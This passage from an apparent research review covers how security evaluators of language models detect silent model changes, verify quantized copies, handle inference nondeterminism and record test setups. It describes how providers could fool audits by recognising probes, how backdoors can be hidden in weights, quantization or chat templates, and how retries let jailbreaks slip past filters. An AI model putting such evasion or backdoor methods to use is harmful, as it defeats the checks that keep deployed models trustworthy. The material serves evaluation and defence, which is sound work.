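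The choice of prompts limits what the test can find. A new jailbreak filter doesn't affect continuations of Wikipedia articles, so a service tested only on those would pass even though its security had changed. An evaluator can use attack prompts instead. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer the official models, with those of the official services. They used the harmful requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and two sets of mathematics and science questions. At one shadow API, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini both differed from the originals on the mathematics and science questions. The researchers warn that a pass doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the answers collected.

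An evaluator who has the model's weights needs only one answer per prompt from the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) rank the service's answer to each prompt among many answers generated with the authentic model. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. An excess of high or low ranks over many prompts suggests a different model. Because the evaluator can use ordinary user requests and send each only once, the provider is unlikely to notice the audit.

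Fingerprinting methods detect coarser differences. Ristea and Mavroudis note that LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy using eight queries. But those queries were chosen to be sensitive to large differences between models and hardly sensitive to small ones. LLMmap is therefore useful for exposing a reseller that passes off a cheap model as an expensive one, but poorly suited to detecting small changes to a snapshot.

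### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the chosen token along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These log probabilities contain much more information than the token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to monitor services at very low cost.

The evaluator sends a single letter, "x", asks for one token in return and stores the log probabilities. They fluctuate between identical requests, so one pair of answers can't show a change. The evaluator collects N answers at each of two times and averages the log probability of every token i, which gives ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ. If a token is missing from one answer's list, the lowest value on that list takes its place. The test statistic is the average gap over all n tokens seen:

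S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

Shuffling the answers between the two groups gives a p-value, as with the MMD. The method works even though the prompt is unrelated to security, because training or quantizing a model usually changes all its weights and therefore its output probabilities for almost any input.

To compare methods, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, adding random noise to its weights or removing some of them. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The AUC in the table is the probability that a test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The last column assumes one answer to each of the method's prompts every hour, at a price close to GPT-4.1's.

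| Method | Probes | AUC (95% interval) | Share of weights removed before detection became reliable | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 text continuations | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | 50% | $146 |

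The first two intervals overlap heavily, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower price. Model Equality Testing did much worse here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because most of the TinyChange alterations change the model far less than reducing its precision to 4 bits does. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than ordinary training does.

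Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They flagged a change only if the statistic exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was also large in absolute terms. Under this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 15% of the total, even though they observed each endpoint for less than three months on average. A study that takes about three months therefore runs a real risk that one of its targets will change partway through.

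They couldn't confirm what had happened. Nebius said it makes changes regularly but wouldn't give details, Lambda also declined, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial change in how the service converts text to tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same. The researchers find it notable that 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, but such models made up about four fifths of the endpoints.

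Monitoring flagged no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Less than a year later, OpenAI's backend code for that name took 129 different values in two months. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that this much variation in the serving setup is enough to defeat tests that treat a model's output as a stand-in for the model. The monitoring results are evidence against this, and most of the variation may have no effect that a caller could measure. However, the two studies cover different months, and the monitoring's strict rule for flagging changes would have missed small ones.

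The method has several limits. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered the researchers through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Testing the first token can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens answers. The test also doesn't distinguish new weights from new serving software. The letter "x" should not trigger a filter for harmful requests, so a security evaluator also needs attack probes to detect changes to the filter. A sensible approach is to track log probabilities every hour and rerun the attacks whenever the log probabilities change sharply.

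### Word counts and sentiment

When a service returns only text and the evaluator has no reference model, simple properties of the text can still reveal a change. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. For each text they computed features such as the number of words, the variety of vocabulary and how positive the language was. They then compared the two sets of texts one feature at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

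D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

For example, if 40% of the old texts and 55% of the new ones have at most 100 words, D is at least 0.15. Testing many features increases the risk of a false alarm, so the researchers divided the significance level by the number of features or used Fisher's method, which combines p-values from independent tests by adding their logarithms.

To measure sensitivity, they mixed texts from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with texts from its successor in different proportions. With 11,000 texts in each set, word count alone distinguished mixtures whose proportions differed by 3 percentage points in 97% of cases. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished a 2-point difference in 84% of cases, but no feature detected a 1-point difference. OpenAI retired text-davinci-003 in January 2024, and two current snapshots may differ less than these models did.

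Their most relevant experiment for security concerns the system prompt. They added a sentence to the prompt of a Llama 3 model that told it to ignore the statement that it was the darkest and saddest model ever. Individually, the model's reviews looked normal, but over 3,000 reviews the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than chance could explain. A version with "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test can therefore detect a hidden change in the instructions, but the direction of the shift doesn't reliably indicate what the new instructions are.

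Dima and colleagues present this as a cheap alternative to benchmarks because the features need almost no computing power. But an evaluator who pays for every answer may spend more on the 11,000 texts than on the security evaluation itself. The method suits companies that already store many answers from their normal business.

### When only some requests reach another model

A reseller can save money by sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time on the advertised model and 50% on the substitute, and one request in ten goes to the substitute, the evaluator will measure a success rate of 6.8%, more than three times the true rate for the advertised model.

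*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for this case. Honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperature, penalize repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. A test that compares a service with a single reference setup may therefore wrongly flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL* instead defines a set of legitimate setups and treats a service as honest if any of them could explain its answers.

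The evaluator needs the weights of the advertised model but only one answer per prompt from the service. Each answer is scored by how surprising its tokens are to the advertised model. The surprisal sₜ of a token is −log of the probability that the model gives it at temperature T. The model's own probabilities also determine the surprisal Hₜ to expect on average at that point and its variance σₜ². The score of an answer is

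z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

A provider's choice of settings tends to shift the scores of all answers together. The evaluator removes most of this shift by choosing the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. An answer from a different model tends to stay surprising at any temperature. The evaluator then counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a limit. The researchers simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate setups and found the count that 95% of audits stayed within for each setup. They used the highest of these counts as the limit. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

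The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. To measure detection, they replaced some of the advertised model's answers with real answers from other models. The table shows the share of audits that flagged the service when 10% of the requests for Qwen3.8-27B went to a substitute.

| Substitute | Short answers, 200 requests | Short answers, 400 requests | Long answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 400 requests |
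| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from Qwen's developer | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

The test is good at detecting a substitute from another company but poor at detecting the previous release of the same model. In an audit of 200 requests, about 20 answers come from the substitute, and few of those look unusual if the substitute is closely related to the original model. When the developer's own platform served the older release and the answers were long, the detection rate rose to only 7% even when a quarter of the requests went to that release. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took between two and eight minutes on a graphics processor.

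Mei and colleagues report that Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test detected none of these 10% substitutions in short answers. They adapted both methods themselves and tested them against the same wide range of honest setups, which makes detection harder. That is a fair test of how well the methods work under honest variation, but it doesn't contradict the results Gao and colleagues obtained against a single reference.

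A service can pass the audit and still give different security results. The legitimate setups include 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and services running 4-bit weights passed almost every audit with short answers. Yet in the secret-key game, the success rate of attacks on quantized Llama models varied with precision and even more with the build. Fitting the temperature also hides a difference in sampling that an attacker with many attempts could exploit. A failed audit doesn't prove fraud, either. One Qwen service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

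### Providers that recognize the probes

A provider that knows the probes can defeat any behavioural test. It could keep the old system running, send requests that match the probes there and send everything else to the new one. The evaluator would then be comparing the old system with itself, so no statistical test would raise an alarm more often than it would for an unchanged service, even with more answers to the same probes. A provider could also train the new system until its answers to the probes match the old ones.

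The letter "x" is especially easy to recognize. Chauvin and colleagues admit this but think a provider would suffer more if caught faking its answers than if caught making an unannounced update. Providers can also obstruct the test unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token request there.

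Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several detection methods under such evasions, including quantizing the model and randomly mixing in a substitute. Text-based tests worked against some evasions and failed against others, while log probabilities gave stronger evidence where a service returned them. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the study concluded that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions. API-TAIL's later success against 10% mixing narrows that conclusion for open-weight models, but not for substitutes closely related to the advertised model or for hosted models whose weights are private.

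Ristea and Mavroudis propose splitting the probes into a public set and a private one. Anyone can rerun the public probes to verify a published comparison. The evaluator replaces the private probes periodically, because the provider can read every request it receives. If the private probes show a change and the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the public set. The requests should also come from different accounts and places and look like normal use. This is harder for security evaluators, because a jailbreak attempt doesn't look like normal use and may trigger the provider's monitoring.

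### Signed answers and mathematical proofs

With attestation, the evaluator checks a signed statement about the system that produced the answers instead of comparing the answers themselves. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. At the start, the environment records a fingerprint of the weights and the serving configuration. It also creates a signing key and issues a report that ties the key to this fingerprint. The service signs every answer with the key, and the evaluator checks the signature and the report without seeing the weights. If two answers come with the same fingerprint, the same recorded weights and configuration produced them.

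If attestation had covered the filter, the second team in the model-x example would have seen a new fingerprint after the provider retrained it, and known that they weren't reproducing the original test. If the provider had attested the weights but run the filter on ordinary servers, the fingerprint would have stayed the same. A new fingerprint also doesn't show whether a change matters, since a harmless repair and a new set of weights both produce one.

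The evaluator has to trust the maker of the hardware, whose keys are used to authenticate the attestation report. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the evaluator must also trust the provider to set up the environment correctly, but doesn't have to trust it not to tamper with the environment later, because the tampering would be detectable. However, a provider that controls the whole attestation system could still cheat.

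A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced the answer, and the proof reveals nothing else about the weights. Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. Chauvin and colleagues note that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, and each proof is about 200 kilobytes. At five minutes each, proofs for one round of 430 probes would take about 36 hours. TOPLOC, from 2025, needs much less computation. It uses a type of hash that tolerates small numerical differences between machines, but it also needs the provider's cooperation.

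None of this helps most evaluators yet. In May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that attested inference at commercial scale would need key-management infrastructure that doesn't exist for AI systems. In October, Mei and colleagues still described commercial APIs as returning only text.

Evaluators can run behavioural tests today without anyone's permission, and the tests measure what a security evaluator cares about. Rerunning the attacks shows whether the success rate has changed, which checking a signature cannot. But behavioural tests give only a probability, and not even that if the provider knows the probes. Attestation is most useful where a provider has a reason to hide a change. For example, an auditor who approved a model before release may want to know whether customers later receive the same one. If behavioural tests find no difference, the auditor still can't be sure there is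 none, while two attestation reports would settle whether the recorded configuration is the same. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend attestation for regulators and behavioural monitoring for research. Academic evaluators rarely have the power to demand attestation, and most of the changes they need to catch are routine updates that nobody is trying to hide.

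## What does it take to freeze an open-weight model?

An evaluator who downloads a model's weights has a copy that the developer can't update or withdraw. Fully freezing a model requires such a copy, but the output also depends on the other files that turn the attacker's words into numbers, and on the software and chips that do the arithmetic and round the results. A change to any of these can change an answer even if the weights stay the same.

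### The commit and the file hashes

Most developers publish open-weight models on Hugging Face. Each model has a repository there, and every change to the repository creates a commit with its own hash. Download tools normally fetch the newest commit unless the user names another one, so a repository name behaves like an alias for the newest commit.

In June 2024, Microsoft updated its small model Phi-3-mini without changing the name. Microsoft's model card, *Phi 3 mini 4k Instruct* (2024), compares the two versions. The score for producing JSON, a structured text format, rose from 11.5 to 52.3, and the average over seven benchmarks rose from 21.9 to 36.7. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, rose only from 68.8 to 70.9.

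The comparison includes no attacks, but the JSON result could matter for security tests because agents often call tools by writing JSON. If the older version couldn't write a valid call, an injected instruction to forward an email would fail for that reason alone, and the update could make the model look less secure. If a paper names only "Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct", readers can't tell which version was tested. Microsoft gave the commit ID of the older version, which begins with ff07dc01, so users could still download it.

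Copies of a model have the same ambiguity. Other people convert popular models into new formats and publish them in their own repositories, where the commit hashes don't show which version of the original was converted. In *Maybe note in the readme if this uses the new 'June release'*, HenkPoley asked the publisher of one such copy of Phi-3-mini to state which version it came from.

A commit covers more than the weights. The commits listed under sytelus's *Phrasing and other minor changes to sync with other readme* (2024), a proposed edit to the Phi-3-mini repository, include one that changes the chat format and another that changes the Python file that configures the model. A team that records only the hash of the weight files would miss both changes.

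Evaluators also need hashes of the files they loaded, because these files can differ from those in the repository commit if someone converts a file or copies the wrong one into a shared folder. If the repository later disappears, another team can use the hashes to check that an archived copy is the right one.

### Tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and adapters

The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. If an update changes how it splits a word, the same prompt reaches the weights as different numbers, and the answer can change. Attacks that use odd spellings or rare characters are probably the most sensitive to this. Evertz and colleagues warn that even small changes to a tokenizer or system prompt can affect behaviour.

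The chat template, which puts the markers around each message, can also add text. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so a test that runs past midnight sends different prompts on the second day. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found this while comparing graphics processors (GPUs). In tests that ran over two calendar days, the date alone accounted for differences of up to 37.6% that looked like a hardware effect. The researchers then fixed the date for all reported experiments.

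Some templates also insert a default system prompt if the evaluator supplies none, so a run reported as having "no system prompt" may have used the template's default. The safest check is to save the exact token IDs that the software passes to the model. A second team can compare these with its own and notice a difference in the tokenizer, template or default prompt before it runs any attacks.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model without replacing the original files. In the common LoRA type, the software adds a correction to a weight matrix W:

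W′ = W + s × B × A

An adapter corrects a weight matrix W using two narrow matrices, A and B, and a number s that sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of width 16 needs only about 131,000. Even an adapter this small can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Loading it doesn't change the hash of the original weights, so the evaluator also has to record the adapter's hash and strength.

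### Quantized copies

People who run models on their own computers often use quantized copies, usually made by a third party. In GGUF, a file format used with llama.cpp and Ollama, many copies store a small whole-number code for each weight and a scale for each block of weights. The software recovers each weight approximately as scale × code. With a scale of 0.10, the closest code for a weight of 0.37 is 4, which gives 0.40. With a scale of 0.12, the closest code is 3, which gives 0.36.

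The quantization program searches for the scales that give the smallest error. It can also use calibration data, which are statistics collected by running the model on sample text, to keep the most important weights accurate. Two teams can therefore get different files from the same weights if they use different sample text. The earlier secret-key experiments showed how much attack success can differ between builds with the same nominal precision.

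Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied whether outsiders could verify such copies. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no usable weight file. For each of the other 198, they checked whether the publisher had recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate a typical file bit for bit from the full-precision weights.

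None of the 198 repositories passed. None fully recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings), and GGUF has no field for it. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp release. In 148 repositories, the only missing checklist item was the record of the software version and build environment. The other 50 also lacked the source weights or the calibration file. The zero pass rate partly reflects a strict test that the format made impossible to pass, so it doesn't mean that nobody could recreate the files.

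Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories whose publisher had shared unusually complete information. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they recreated one. They then added two missing details: the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model and which a label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully specify, and a compiler setting that controls whether a × b + c is rounded once or twice. With both, they recreated seven of the eight files on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor. The file they couldn't recreate on either processor came from an older release of llama.cpp, and none of the six builds they tried matched it.

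A team that wants to preserve a quantization recipe has to keep the calibration file itself, because the name of the calibration text isn't enough to reproduce it exactly. Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration statistics for one model from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but the differences changed 141 of the 335 tensors (blocks of weights) in the quantized model.

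Most of these differences are probably harmless. In one test, the compiler setting changed 0.22% of the weights and had no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text. Liu and Tsai did not test whether the setting affected refusals or attack success.

### What a signature proves

A signature on a file proves that the holder of a key approved exactly those bytes. If a developer signs the full-precision weights, the signature doesn't cover a quantized copy. The maker of the copy can sign it too, but that doesn't rule out a backdoor, because somebody who planted one could also sign the file.

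A file that differs only slightly from an honest copy can still be unsafe. Liu and Tsai changed weights in a single row, by amounts too small for their statistical checks to flag, and made a model answer that the opposite of hot is "hot". Recreating the file exactly would expose such an edit, but not an attack in which the developer prepares the full-precision weights so that bad behaviour appears only after honest quantization. Attackers can also put a backdoor in the chat template without changing the weights.

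To reproduce a security result, a second team needs only the hash of the quantized file that the first team tested, as long as somebody has kept the file. If the file is lost, the team has to recreate it. Recreating it also matters if the paper attributes its result to the developer's model, since the quantized file might not be a faithful copy of that model. Liu and Tsai compared hashes of individual tensors because the quantization program can write a local folder path into the file, which changes the hash of the whole file but not the model.

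### Why temperature 0 can give different answers

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores can vary slightly. Computers round to a limited number of digits after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. The exact sum is 1012. Adding in pairs and adding from left to right give different results:

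(1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4 → (1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

Left to right, every 4 disappears in rounding. In pairs, two of them first become 8, which is large enough to affect the result.

A model performs a huge number of such sums for each token, and the inference engine (the software that runs the model) picks an order that keeps the GPU busy. It also processes several requests together in a batch. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a request arrives alone, and the engine splits its sum between two parts of the GPU and combines the halves. When four requests arrive together, there are enough sums to give each part whole ones, so the engine adds each sum from left to right. The same request then gets a slightly different score, even though the calculation uses no text from the other requests.

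*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that these differences rarely change which token has the highest score. They can do so when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two runs continued from different words.

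Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Researchers disagree about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to how the GPU schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is incomplete, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical bits every time. It says the main cause on a shared server is batch size, which depends on how many other people are sending requests.

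A new version of the engine can also use a different order. Some engines time several ways of doing a calculation and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three types of GPU, it picked the same method on all three for only three of nine calculations. Repeating the search on one GPU picked a different method for one of the nine. Two teams using the same engine version may therefore run different arithmetic.

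Numerical precision determines how large the rounding errors are. The common 16-bit format BF16 keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on the mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups in BF16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a 500-question test, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

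Changing the hardware alone can alter the result, because GPU generations round differently inside their matrix units. Splitting a model across more GPUs also changes the order in which partial sums are added, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses. On recent Nvidia chips, software may also silently round the inputs of a computation labeled "FP32" to a shorter format unless the user turns this off.

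These experiments used mathematics, programming and general questions rather than attacks, so they don't show how much batching changes an attack success rate. Batching probably matters most for prompts that the model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply with, since a tiny difference could decide the outcome.

### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They are slower, though, because the fastest order for a small batch is not the fastest for a large one.

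LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used inference engine. In 50 trials with the normal mode, one prompt produced up to 18 different answers, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so users can exactly repeat even answers sampled at higher temperatures.

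Later papers reported larger slowdowns. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Turning on SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites drops of up to 52% in tokens per second for Llama 3 models with the same mode, and Zhao and colleagues report drops of up to 74% with another engine, vLLM. With a 74% drop, a ten-hour evaluation would take about 38 hours, compared with about 13 at the average slowdown LMSYS measured.

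Two of these papers propose methods with less overhead. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, then rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and discards everything after a mismatch. CoRun processes each new prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests, so that the order of addition never changes.

| Method | What can vary without changing the answer | Reported speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
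| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Batch size | 42 seconds for 1,000 requests, compared with 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (LMSYS) | Batch size | 34% longer on average |
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | Batch size, for requests that need it | Cost grows with the share of such requests |
| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | Batch size and position in the batch | 32.6 ms per generation step, compared with 19.4 normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels |
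| ReproFuse (Cooper and colleagues) | Batch sizes up to 64 and three Nvidia GPU generations, for most of the arithmetic | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method that computes in FP32 |

In this table, only ReproFuse is designed to give identical results on different types of GPU. It fixes the order of operations in the linear layers, which perform most of the computation, but leaves other parts of the model unchanged. CoRun's guarantee explicitly excludes changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs that share the model. An evaluator who uses a deterministic mode therefore still has to record all of these.

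### Identical answers or similar success rates

Most security claims are about rates, so a second team only needs a success rate that differs from the first by no more than chance would explain. Suppose an attack succeeds in 150 of 500 attempts (30%) on one type of GPU and in 140 of 500 (28%) on another. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 ± 5.6 percentage points, so the second result supports the first even if none of the answers match word for word.

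Identical output can also give false confidence. A deterministic server that refuses a request at temperature 0 will refuse it every time, but an attacker who uses a higher temperature may succeed on the third attempt. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling repeatedly at a temperature above 0 and reporting error bars, or using FP32 if the budget allows only one run at temperature 0. Repeated sampling suits most security evaluations better because attackers can try again. But repeated runs on one machine can't show how much the attack success rate would vary on others.

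Bit-for-bit repetition is necessary when the claim concerns one output. For example, an auditor may need to replay the exact steps by which an agent leaked a file, or a developer may deny that its model gave a certain answer. Exact repetition also helps to isolate the effect of a small change. If a team runs the same prompts with and without a new filter on a deterministic setup, the filter must have caused every difference, whereas on an ordinary server some answers would have changed even without the filter.

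With SGLang's seeds, an evaluator can combine the two approaches by drawing 500 random answers to estimate a rate and later regenerating any one of them on the same setup.

### Open weights on someone else's servers

Many open-weight models are too large for a research group's own machines, so evaluators often pay a company that already runs them. The evaluator is then using a hosted model, and the host chooses the commit, the quantization, the template and the engine, and can change any of them under the same name. The evaluator can still download the weights and hash every file, but the hashes apply only to that copy, and the 2024 audit of Llama services showed that the host's copy can differ.

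Even the host does not fully control the batch size, because it depends on how many customers are sending requests. A host could use a deterministic mode, but it would have to slow down other customers' requests or dedicate machines to the evaluator. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic inference was used mostly for debugging and verification.

An evaluator can regain most of the control by renting only the hardware and installing the files on it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If that costs too much for the whole study, the evaluator can run most attempts through a host and repeat a sample of them on its own installation. The sample can't be very small. If 30% of 2,000 attempts succeed through the host, repeating 200 of them would reliably detect only a difference of about 10 percentage points or more. If the success rates clearly disagree, the evaluator should report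 the host's rate as a result about that host's service, not about the published weights.

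## What should the record of a tested model contain?

Most research papers on language-model security omit details that readers need to identify the tested models exactly. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 and found model ambiguity throughout 53 of them (73.6%) and in part of another 9 (12.5%). None of these 62 papers discussed the problem. Researchers discussed some other weaknesses much more often. For example, 60% of the papers that relied on labels from a language model without checking them properly discussed that weakness.

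### How reviewers labelled the papers

The review covered eight leading conferences in security and software engineering. Two of fifteen reviewers independently labelled each paper, then discussed their disagreements. A group of ten took the cases that a pair couldn't settle. For each type of flaw, the reviewers asked whether it applied to the paper, whether it was present, whether it affected all the results or only some, and whether the paper discussed it.

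To avoid being marked for model ambiguity, a paper had to give the model ID, the snapshot of each hosted model, and the commit ID and quantization level of each downloaded one. It also had to say whether the researchers used a hosted model through the API or the web interface, because the two can have different filters and system prompts. Reviewers labeled the ambiguity "present" if even one detail was missing, or "partly present" if the gap affected only some of the models, such as one in three. They made an exception if readers could still work out the version, for instance because the repository had only one commit when the paper came out.

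A paper that omitted only a commit ID therefore got the same label as one that just wrote "ChatGPT". The 73.6% is the share of papers that fell short of full identification. Many may have come close, but Evertz and colleagues don't break the figure down by missing detail. The label seems fairly reliable, since the reviewers' Fleiss' kappa was 0.69, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the surrogate fallacy, kappa was only 0.27.

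Keeping complete records is difficult even for researchers who study the problem. Evertz and colleagues published tables of the models used in their own experiments, with the snapshot or commit, quantization, access type and access date. The table for the hate-speech experiment omits gpt-4.1-mini, a helper model that checked keywords, although the paper's text gives its snapshot. The system prompt appears only as "default unspecified".

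*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) later built a database of public results for AI benchmarks in general, not just security ones. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric it examined, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the limit on output length from 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

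These figures don't show that reporting has become worse since 2024. The required settings don't include the model version, so the study doesn't measure how often the version is missing. The database also takes many results from leaderboards and converted log files, so it may lack settings that teams published elsewhere.

### The fields of a complete record

The table lists what a security evaluator should record. The last column shows how much of this information an outsider can find out about a hosted model.

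| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it | Known for a hosted model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Hosted: name requested and name returned. Downloaded: repository, commit, file hashes, quantization, adapters | Nobody can tell which version produced the result | The names only |
| Access route and provider | API, app or cloud reseller; account type; region | A second team may meet different filters under the same name | The caller's side, but rarely the provider's routing |
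| Dates and times | First and last call to each model, in UTC | Readers can't match the test to changes the provider announced | Yes |
| Configuration | System prompt, chat template, sampling settings, reasoning effort, token limits, serving software | A second team has to guess the settings | What the caller sends, but not all defaults or the serving software |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, who ran them, any special access | Readers credit the weights with the work of a filter | Whether access was standard, but rarely the filter's version |
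| Agent software and tools | Version, tool descriptions, step limit, test environment | A broken tool looks like resistance to attack | Yes, except for tools that the provider runs |
| Attacker and judge models | The same details as for the target, plus their prompts and any human checks | The success rate changes although the target hasn't | As limited as for the target |
| Evaluation code | Commit hash, package versions, version of the test set | A bug fix looks like a change in the model | Yes |
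| Number of attempts | Attempts per goal, stopping rule, repeats, token budget | Readers can't compare success rates | Yes |
| Errors and refusals | Number of each kind, how each one counts, rules for retries | Technical failures look like failed attacks | Partly, since a block and a refusal can look alike |

The record should include the attacker model, the judge's settings and the number of queries, because measured attack success varies with all three, as Hong and colleagues stress.

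An evaluator who can't find out a detail about a model should write "not disclosed" instead of leaving the field empty. Evertz and colleagues do this for the quantization of hosted models. Readers can then tell whether the provider withheld a detail or the researchers forgot to record it, and which gaps a later team might be able to fill.

Errors can affect the result more than their number suggests. If S of N runs succeed and E runs end in an error, the success rate without errors would have been somewhere between

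S / N and (S + E) / N

With 90 successes and 100 timeouts in 1,000 runs, the attack success rate is between 9% and 19%, depending on how many of the timed-out attacks would have succeeded. Dropping the timeouts and reporting 90 out of 900, or 10%, as many teams would, gives a fair estimate only if timeouts are equally common in successful and failed attacks. In an agent test, timeouts may be more common in successful attacks, because an agent that follows an injected instruction takes extra steps and is more likely to run out of time.

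Automatic retries can distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose the evaluation software treats a blocked answer as a technical error and resends the request up to three times. If an attack has a 10% chance of getting past the filter on each try, it has a 34% chance over four tries (1 − 0.9⁴). The team would think it had made one attempt per run, and could discover the mistake only from a log of every call.

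### Once per study and on every call

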